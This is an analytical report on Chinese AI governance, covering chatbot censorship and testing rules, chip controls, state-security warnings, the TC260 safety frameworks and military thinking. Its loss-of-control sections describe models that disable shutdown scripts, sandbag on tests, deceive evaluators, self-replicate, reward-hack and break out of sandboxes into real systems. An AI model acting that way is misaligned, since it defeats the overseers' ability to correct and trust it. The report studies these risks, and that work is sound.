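At the second study session, on 25 April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges", according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, but the summary includes no examples of the risks.

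Xi used the word "controllable" (*kekong*) in two senses at that session. He repeated the leadership's usual call for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. He also wanted China to have "autonomously controllable" chips and basic software. "Autonomously controllable" is a standard term for technology that foreigners cannot withhold.

The white paper came out less than three weeks later. It describes AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as double-edged and their risks as unpredictable, and it promises faster legislation on AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the official translators wrote "AI safety and security", which suggests they thought the government meant both.

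AI then entered the five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature adopted in March 2026. Harris's *Plenums and Plans in China* (2026) explains that the plan follows detailed guidelines from the Party's Central Committee. Those guidelines, of October 2025, listed AI among the emerging fields in which the state should build up its national security capacity. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. The chip restrictions seem to have shaped the plan at least as much as AI's new popularity. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) describes technological dominance as a core national security goal of the plan, and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge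 of "extraordinary measures" to achieve it.

### From doctrine to a chatbot's answer

The main binding rules on chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid several kinds of content, including anything that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

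Suppose a company is building a chatbot for students, and a student might ask it how the Communist Party could lose power. In February 2024, the national standards committee set out what the company has to do. A national standard with the same basic procedure took effect in November 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 document.

The company first samples each source of training data and drops the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. After collecting the data, its staff check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and 96% must pass. The company also compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering.

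Next the company tests the model. It writes at least 2,000 questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot, which must give acceptable answers to 90%. The chatbot must also refuse 95% of a set of at least 500 questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of another set of at least 500 that it should. This last set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so the company cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. The model has to distinguish questions about how the National People's Congress works from questions about how to replace it.

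The company then applies for registration by sending its own assessment, keywords and test questions to the provincial office of the CAC, which forwards them to the national office. Officials also test the model. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. After the launch, the company must monitor the chatbot's output. If it finds banned content, it must stop generating it, delete it, correct the model and report it.

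A model that answers 90% of the test questions acceptably may fail on 100 out of 1,000, which is a high failure rate for questions about overthrowing the state. This is probably why companies add a separate filter to the model. Users of DeepSeek's chatbot have seen it begin answering a question on a sensitive subject and then delete the answer.

Since September 2025, other rules have required services to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms have to look for the hidden labels and warn users about content that carries them. These rules help against fraud as well as political rumours.

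Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. A new article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. It sets no penalties for developers. Another amended article writes the Party's leadership and the holistic national security concept into the law. Officials know the rules remain a patchwork. In November 2025 senior officials called for legal "red lines" for AI (China Daily, 2025), and ten months later the subheading of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) stated that technology was outpacing existing laws.

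### Chips, software and the charge against the United States

The government is more open about its dependence on foreign technology in Chinese than in English. The Chinese text of the white paper admits that others still control some of the core technologies China needs. The official English version omits this and a remark that the economic recovery is not yet on firm ground. The translators may only have been shortening a long sentence, but both passages they cut acknowledge weaknesses.

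China does depend on foreign technology for AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the machines and design software needed to make such chips in China also came largely from abroad. A developer with fewer or slower chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer users. In 2025, Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and said China had to face its shortcomings "head-on".

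Chinese officials do not accept that these controls are about security. In the white paper, the government accuses "certain countries" of waging trade, technology and information wars in the name of security. It calls the right to development a red line in relations with Washington, and says neither country may deprive the other of this right in order to keep its own lead. State Security Minister Chen Yixin made a broader charge in September 2026. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) summarises him as saying that countries ahead in AI may use national security as a reason to control technology, monopolise industry standards and build closed ecosystems.

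Some evidence supports the charge. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. But Sullivan saw that lead as a matter of security. The Chinese government regards technological strength as the basis of its own security, so it is not well placed to call this a pretext.

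At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi urged all countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). But his own concept covers 20 fields, from food to the deep sea. In the white paper, the government answers that it pursues neither "over-securitization nor absolute security", only the country's survival and sustainable development, an answer the United States could also give. In the same point of his speech, Xi demanded that AI always remain under human control, combining a concern that AI safety researchers share with a complaint about American policy.

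In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explains the method, called distillation. Someone sends a model millions of questions through false accounts and uses the answers to train another model to behave the same way. If Kratsios is right, Chinese companies have found a partial way around their dependence, though it works only while there is a better foreign model to copy.

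Chinese leaders also worry about the cultural influence of foreign models. Xi said in July that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures, a milder version of Putin's warning about models trained on someone else's values. China is less exposed to this danger than most countries because OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially serve users in mainland China, and the 2023 measures allow regulators to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

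### Public warnings from the Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. It was once very secretive, but in 2023 it decided to raise its public profile through social media and has since posted several warnings about AI on the messaging app WeChat. Some are about secrets leaving the country, and others are about harmful content coming in.

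In October 2024 the ministry warned that AI tools store what people type into them. According to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024), it added that a tool might infer sensitive facts from data on people who handle confidential matters, even if none of them revealed a secret outright. In June 2026 it warned about relay services, which pass users' questions to AI models and return the answers. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that Chinese developers increasingly use them to reach Claude and GPT. A relay's operator can read and keep whatever passes through it. The ministry's post, available in English in Ministry of State Security's *AI Transfer Stations*, mentions operators without proper qualifications, leaks of private data and the resale of users' information. The warning also applies to relays for Chinese models.

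The warnings about incoming content are more political. In July 2025 the ministry said that biased data or manipulated algorithms could produce ideologically slanted content, which "anti-China hostile forces abroad" could use to incite unrest. It considered the danger greatest in the first hours of a sensitive incident, when emotions run high and reliable information is scarce. Global Times (2025) also reports the ministry's claim that certain Western countries run large numbers of accounts that exploit subjects such as gender conflict and labour disputes.

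A month later, the ministry called false and biased material in training data a fundamental challenge to AI safety, as Zou (2025) reports in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*. The ministry cited a finding that harmful output rises by 11.2% when only 0.01% of the training text is false. Data poisoning is a well-known problem in computer science that developers anywhere would take seriously.

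Chen's article of 13 September 2026 carries more weight than these posts because a minister signed it and the CAC's own journal published it. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) stresses that Chen linked AI governance to the five-year plan's programme for modernising national security. Chen warned that adversaries could use AI to endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security. According to Сизов, he was most concerned about "hostile forces" that wage cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to change how a population perceives, thinks and decides. They could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to invent political rumours and deepen social divisions. Cowhig, who translated the article, points out in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) that propaganda once needed many writers, whereas AI can cheaply mass-produce persuasive, varied messages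 that appear to come from different people.

Chen also discussed spying and sabotage. AI can help foreign intelligence services gather and sort state, commercial and personal data. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his concern about weaknesses in critical systems, which AI is getting better at finding and exploiting. American officials have the same fear about China.

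Around the same time, the heads of several American AI companies were calling for slower work on the most advanced models. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, observes that Chinese executives and leaders had said little about runaway development, and concludes that the Party worries mainly about its political control. Chen's priorities support this reading. Other leaders' silence is weaker evidence, because Chinese officials rarely debate such matters in public and Xi had demanded human control of AI only two months earlier.

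A counter-intelligence service tends to see foreign agents behind a new technology, and the ministry is also trying to persuade the public. *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* (Purbrick, 2025) finds that its online campaigns are meant to teach citizens about threats and make them suspicious of foreigners, especially Westerners. The ministry's influence nevertheless seems to be growing, according to *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025). Its technical warnings are mostly sound whatever its motives, but its claims about foreign-run accounts are much harder for outsiders to check.

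### Development as a condition of security

A sentence in the Chinese text of the white paper translates as "not developing is the greatest insecurity". The official English version has the milder "stagnation leads to insecurity". The reasoning is that a country needs wealth and technology to protect itself, so one that stops developing loses the means to do so. The white paper's preface refers to the Opium War of 1840, which Chinese officials treat as the start of a century of defeats by technologically stronger powers. The government adds that insecurity holds back development, so the state has to pursue development and security at the same time.

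The same pairing of development and security appears throughout Chinese writing on AI, including the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Chen treats innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline requirement. *人工智能法* (杨建军, 张凌寒, 周辉 and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays on a future AI law, presents safety and development as a dialectical unity. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao (2025) describes the aim more plainly as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against unchecked development.

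When officials speak of development, they mainly mean the use of AI throughout the economy. One contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's message to the Politburo argued that after ChatGPT appeared, the government chose to improve access to computing power and data across the country instead of concentrating resources on a few companies pursuing AI with general human-level ability. The government's "AI Plus" programme covers fields from manufacturing to elderly care. By mid-2026, more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications, so a fault in a popular model could affect many of them.

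In drawing up the 2023 measures, regulators relaxed the rules that would have crippled the industry but made no concessions on the Party's authority. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy and dropped the deadline, but kept the political bans.

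The argument is convincing for chips, because a country that cannot make them depends on those that can. It is less convincing for the most advanced models, because building them faster does nothing to prevent faults in them. The formula also gives no guidance when development and security conflict, so the leaders of the day must choose. A government that considers stagnation the greatest threat to its security will probably find it hard to agree to a pause in development. The same is true in Washington, where officials often say the real danger is falling behind China.

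### Whether "safety" means censorship

Critics such as Colville of China Media Project argue that the rules on chatbots show what Chinese officials really mean by AI safety. Lithuania's state security department, VSD, reports that Chinese chatbots avoid subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek's chatbot even says "we" when it explains China's position. Lithuania's government has long been in a dispute with Beijing, but anyone with a DeepSeek account can repeat such tests.

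Censorship is only part of what the rules do. The national standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and only eight are in the group on core socialist values. The other four groups cover discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of other people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine. Even the socialist values group includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which American companies also try to keep out of their chatbots. The American government has views on content too. Kratsios complained that copying could remove safeguards meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

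This reply is right that the rules are broad, but it understates how much they prioritize politics. The 2024 document sets a minimum of 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. A company in the United States does not have to show officials a list of forbidden political words before the public can use its chatbot, even if officials dislike the chatbot's opinions.

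Defenders can also argue that a system built for censorship can serve other purposes. China now has a regulator that has experience testing models before release and can keep them off the market. Many safety researchers would like to see such a regulator elsewhere. If the leadership wanted to add tests for dangerous abilities, it could build on this system. Sheehan and Singer also see growing concern among Chinese standard-setters about the abuse of open-source models.

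China would have to widen the rules, however, because the 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A company must register a chatbot for students but not a far more capable agent that it keeps inside its laboratory. The OpenAI agents that got around their restrictions in the summer of 2026 were still in training and testing, so a Chinese company could have run similar agents without registering them under these measures.

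## How far do Chinese institutions accept that AI could escape control?

Chinese regulators, state-backed researchers and President Xi have all acknowledged that AI could escape human control, and they have become more specific about the risk. In 2024 official experts treated it as a distant possibility, but by September 2026 they were describing models that disable shutdown commands and deceive their testers. Most of these statements are not binding, however, and Chinese companies publish powerful models that they could not recall.

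### The Framework from 2024 to 2026

The most detailed official text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the CAC. It lists "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" as the last of its risks, under the heading of ethics, and describes how AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. A table at the back matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one listed for this risk is emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and similar sectors, which would help if the software in a power station went wrong but would do little about a model that had copied itself to a server elsewhere.

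The drafters dealt with weapons more practically in 2024. They warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They asked developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data and to trace what customers use their systems for.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, called this a "major leap", as China Daily (2025) reports. In Wang's view, the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The table compares the two versions on three dangers.

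| Danger | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk. Countermeasure: emergency controls for AI in key sectors | A governing principle. Countermeasures: human control at critical stages, circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Weapons knowledge | AI lowers the skill that non-experts need. Countermeasures: no sensitive training data, limits on services, tracing of end use | Terrorists may get the knowledge from models that look things up. Countermeasures include keeping sensitive data out of training |
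| Emotional dependence | No entry of its own. Providers should prevent harm to users' mental health, and users should guard minors against addiction | A growing risk of systems that imitate people |

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it passes a set limit, while one-click control lets an operator stop it by hand. Neither would work if the model had already found a way around it, so safety researchers test whether models interfere with their own shutdown.

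The second version sometimes uses "loss of control" to mean that dangerous knowledge reaches the wrong people, rather than to describe autonomous machines. Sheehan and Singer quote its entry on weapons, which refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". Cleaning the training data is a limited remedy because it does not stop a model from retrieving documents after training, a capability the drafters recognised.

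TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with state research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is showing signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

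The third version, from 2026, also reclassifies disobedient AI, which was treated in 2024 as a future ethical problem and is now listed among the inherent flaws of models, along with made-up answers. It says that a model may break rules to complete a task, take permissions and resources nobody gave it, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. As evidence, it cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and of others that deliberately did worse once they noticed a test. It also describes models that broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test scores and intruded into real systems outside. This matches what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, although the document does not name the company.

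In another passage, the drafters warn that an agent with a legitimate task could form, on its own, the intention to launch a cyberattack. Version 3.0 therefore covers all three conditions for a loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whereas the accounts of Putin's November speech cover only two. Version 3.0 also still includes the older fears. A few pages after the box on disobedient models, the drafters accuse "individual countries" of using export controls to block the global AI supply chain, which puts supplies of chips and software at risk.

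China's central government has been more selective than TC260 about which weapons it links to AI. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent. *AI Safety in China #24*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suspects that the government singled out chemicals to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had just co-hosted.

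### What the Framework obliges anyone to do

None of the three versions is law. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes the first as non-binding guidance, and the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says the same of the third in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen adds that regulators may use it as a benchmark. In the longer Chinese interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he compares it to a ruler that officials can use to measure a company. A developer that ignored the framework might find it harder to get official approval later.

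Parts of the framework have become binding quickly. It began to cover dependence on humanlike AI in September 2025, and Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a ban on AI partners for minors the following year. Measures against loss of control have developed more slowly. The same newsletter describes a TC260 report on agents that deals mainly with leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also includes limits on how independently an agent may act and ways for people to intervene. TC260 proposed eight new standards for agents and prioritised six for the next one to two years.

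Emergency planning is at a similar stage. The first version of the framework already called for emergency plans and drills. The national emergency plan, updated in February 2025, mentions AI. That autumn TC260 issued a guide to emergency response, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers. In January 2026 TC260 released a draft guide on the safe use of AI, whose drafters include Alibaba, Huawei and two of the largest state banks. The committee calls such guides "standard-related technical documents", which carry less force than standards.

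Zhou Hui, a lawyer at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led one of two groups of scholars that have drafted a model AI law. He argues that superintelligent systems could threaten human existence, and that the State Council should have a legal "safety valve" allowing it to suspend the development or use of a particular technology, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Concordia AI notes that Zhou sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

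When version 3.0 of the framework came out, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre told state television that regular professional testing had gaps that urgently needed filling. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that he mentioned poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. The gap in guardrail testing matters for loss of control because a regulator cannot know whether guardrails would work without routinely testing them.

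### What scientists have agreed

Chinese scientists wrote about these dangers in specific terms before officials did. The main forum has been the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed red lines for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take steps to gain undue power. It should not carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or help people build weapons of mass destruction. It also should not mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

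At a meeting in Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. It met again in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the resulting "Shanghai Consensus" called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design.

The first version of the Framework, which appeared six months after the Beijing meeting, also discusses self-replication and power-seeking. These ideas may have come from the scientists, or the scientists and the drafters may have read the same research. There is better evidence that such ideas reach the leadership. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned publicly three months later that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. The preface to version 3.0 of the Framework now contains a similar warning.

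The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, gave these ideas another official outlet in November 2025. Its expert committee published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, to which about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. The paper proposed international emergency procedures under the United Nations, including suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of dangerous models. But Concordia AI found that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. In late 2025, experts could evidently publish such proposals through the regulator's conference without senior officials taking them up.

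China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries is the China AI Safety & Development Association, which a group of leading institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its leaders include Yao, who warned later that year that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The body's Chinese name calls it a "research network" and puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order. The association brings together existing institutions and has no power over companies.

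### What the tests found

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is the most ambitious Chinese attempt to define when a model becomes too dangerous. It sets two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. To decide whether a model has crossed a line, evaluators consider the setting it will operate in, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible.

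The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models on seven risks, and none crossed a red line. All stayed below the yellow line for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research, in which AI develops other AI without proper oversight. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deceiving people strategically. Most models crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

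Another Shanghai team had reached a more alarming result. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University gave two open-weight models the software they needed to act as agents and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a working, separate copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The researchers concluded that AI had already crossed the red line on self-replication. But because the models were following an instruction, the experiment measured their ability to copy themselves and did not show that they would do so against their operators' wishes.

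All these tests are old by the standards of the field. The Shanghai laboratory and two partner institutions later built PACEbench, a more realistic test of hacking ability. In late 2025, none of the seven leading models tested could get past real cyber defences. The researchers concluded that the models of the time posed no significant threat in real attacks, but less than a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

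More recent results come from Concordia AI, which runs a platform for monitoring frontier models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported the platform's finding that in early 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI is the best English-language source on this subject, but it takes part in the work it describes and wants that work to succeed. Its willingness to publish bad news makes its findings more credible.

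The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is closer to the government. In November 2025 it ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control over human-level AI a "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm unlikely in the near term, though very severe. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

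CAICT was more worried about misuse. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Non-experts who described what they wanted in ordinary language obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases the code could do real damage without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards.

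CAICT also observed that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests mostly check whether models comply with Chinese law and values. It began to change this within three months. The second edition of its safety benchmark, from February 2026, added tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

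Companies have made voluntary safety commitments but have not shown that they keep all of them. In July 2025, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework succeeded the pledge that 17 companies had signed in December 2024, adding commitments on international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice.

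### Which humans, and control of what

"Under human control" has become a standard phrase in Chinese statements on AI. A ministry committee used the idea in 2021, and Xi took it up in 2023. That July, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people had to be able to press the stop button at critical moments. However, the phrase expresses a goal without specifying how control might be lost.

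At a Politburo study session in January 2026, Xi Jinping raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that with AI advancing so fast, "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the English version quoted by MIRI. Rebecca Arcesati, a contributor to DigiChina's forum on the speech, identifies this as his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. Two other contributors also saw a change in how seriously the leadership took AI safety.

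Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, which are terms from the Framework, and this suggests that he was drawing on the work of his technical experts. Version 3.0 in turn repeats, almost word for word, Xi's call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and makes it one of five principles. Xi has continued to use the phrase, at the White House on 24 September, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports, and in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

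The phrase can be read as a demand for state control over companies. Everything on Xi's list is something a government does, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Sheehan and Singer write of the Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The Party may find it hard to separate human control from its own. But a company can obey every official order and still have a model that conceals its abilities, and a wish to control companies would not by itself explain why TC260 describes models that sabotage their own shutdown.

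The phrase could also be a diplomatic formula. It often appears before foreign audiences, and it makes China look responsible without requiring it to do anything. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders have more reason to show concern now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, because a country that wants to lead has to engage with other countries' worries. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology told China Daily that version 2.0 was partly a response to international norms.

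The Framework, however, is evidence that the concern is sincere. TC260 has released it each year at a domestic cybersecurity event, and did so in 2025 a week before the UN General Assembly, where China promoted a different initiative. Sheehan and Singer conclude that its main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. This technical document also contains the most specific descriptions of disobedient AI, while Xi's speeches to foreigners are much vaguer. If the concern were mainly for show, one would expect the speeches to be more specific than the Framework.

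The remaining possibility is that Chinese officials mean what AI safety researchers mean, a system that acts against its operators and resists correction. TC260 now clearly includes this meaning, but it is less certain that Xi does. Arcesati found no clear sign in the speech that China's leaders worry about misalignment as the international research community understands it. She also points to an essay, published the day before in the Party's main theory journal, that seems to favour a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power in an age of AI. A society could lose that kind of control even if its AI systems always followed instructions.

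Xi's phrase is probably useful to him because it covers all of these meanings. Foreign negotiators can take the Framework as evidence that Chinese experts understand the technical problem, but they should ask what Chinese officials mean by "human control" before putting it into a joint text.

### Whether the words have consequences

China's open-weight models give sceptics a strong argument. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot use a circuit breaker or one-click control to shut down copies it cannot reach. Version 3.0 concedes much of this, stating that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find their safety rules hard to inspect.

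Yet Chinese companies still publish the weights of their best models, and Xi reaffirmed his support for open source in the same speech in which he warned of losing control. According to Schaefer, this is because Chinese open models are popular around the world and the government sees a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. 华侨网 reports that the journalist who interviewed Wen said version 3.0 draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. But rules for users do not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and users abroad have little reason to follow them.

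China introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, but Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases. When such controls were still a rumour, Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about misaligned models or about losing valuable know-how to foreigners. If the worry was losing know-how, the controls would be an economic security measure, and any safety benefit would be a side effect.

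Companies have begun to show some restraint. Concordia AI's newsletters from autumn 2026 report that Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot limited cyber offence in Kimi, and ByteDance set up a new safety department. They also describe how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). These steps are small, but they take time and money, so they are better evidence of concern than signing a pledge.

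Official language has given loss of control steadily more weight for three years, which is evidence against the sceptics' view. Loss of control first appeared in the last line of an ethics section, then became a governing principle, and later featured in a speech by Xi and a description of real incidents. CAICT gave it a medium-low priority but soon afterwards started testing for it. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the CAC had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. The concern is hard to dismiss as a slogan because so many bodies have taken it up, with more technical content each time.

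But China's binding registration rules still don't cover models in training and testing, the stage at which the models described in version 3.0 misbehaved. Requiring companies by law to test models for deception and resistance to shutdown before using them internally would close that gap. It would also slow Chinese developers down while they are trying to catch up with American ones.

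## What do Russian and Chinese military writers fear from AI?

Military writers in China and Russia mostly fear an enemy whose AI is faster than theirs, or who can fool the AI their own side relies on. They worry less about AI models that deceive their testers and disable shutdown commands, a danger Chinese regulators now describe. Most of these writers are officers, engineers and academics, so their articles are better evidence of what the profession is debating than of war plans.

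### Faster weapons and manipulated minds

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), plans to modernise in three steps, described in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons, and informatisation connects them and collects their data. The last step, intelligentisation, uses AI to process the data and run more of the weapons. The PLA calls the resulting kind of war "intelligentised warfare". *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) dates the concept's adoption as the main model of future conflict to the 2020 edition of a strategy textbook from China's National Defence University.

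PLA writers want AI above all to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from spotting a target to hitting it. Suppose a satellite photographs a warship. An analyst has to recognise it, an officer has to choose a weapon, and a missile crew needs the coordinates before the ship moves. AI could recognise the ship in seconds and give the officer options. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) examined about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by the official newspaper PLA Daily. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentisation, and more of them dealt with decision-making than with unmanned weapons.

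The same writers expect the United States to gain these advantages too. Wang and colleagues quote Shi Haiming and two co-writers, who warn that autonomous weapons would make "an individual hegemonic country" readier to use force abroad. When robots fight in place of its soldiers, a government risks less by starting a war.

According to *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), Chinese theorists believe that success in each form of war depends on a particular kind of supremacy. Informatised war requires supremacy in information, while intelligentised war requires "supremacy of intelligence", which takes better algorithms and data than the enemy has and the ability to disrupt the thinking of the enemy's people. Cognitive warfare, which aims to cause this disruption, mainly targets the opponent's top decision-makers but can extend to a whole population.

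PLA Daily's contributors compare information to ammunition and describe a method of attack borrowed from targeted advertising. An attacker collects data on what people read and buy, works out which messages will influence them, generates those messages, including deepfakes, and delivers them through recommendation algorithms. The PLA evidently expects others to use this method against China. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that the PLA's purchasing requests cover technology for detecting deepfakes as well as for making them. Chinese scholars also worry that AI-generated disinformation could distort the PLA's own strategic decisions.

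### Reflexive control, old and new

Russian writers discuss similar operations under the older term "information confrontation", the struggle between states over both networks and minds, in peacetime and in war. Its aim is information superiority. Puranen and Kukkola describe a sequence in which a country that gains this superiority before a war or at its start can then win control of the air, which frees its ground forces to eliminate any remaining resistance.

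Reflexive control is a Soviet idea for steering an opponent by feeding him information. For example, a general who wants the enemy's reserves to move north first studies how the enemy commander judges intelligence. He then supplies evidence that commander would find convincing, perhaps dummy tanks and a burst of radio traffic. The enemy commander makes the decision himself and may never suspect that he was manipulated. AI could help with both stages by modelling how the opponent reasons and by producing false evidence that is consistent. Tikhanychev's *Battlefield informatization* examines reflexive control through deliberate distortion of information about one's own troops and goals.

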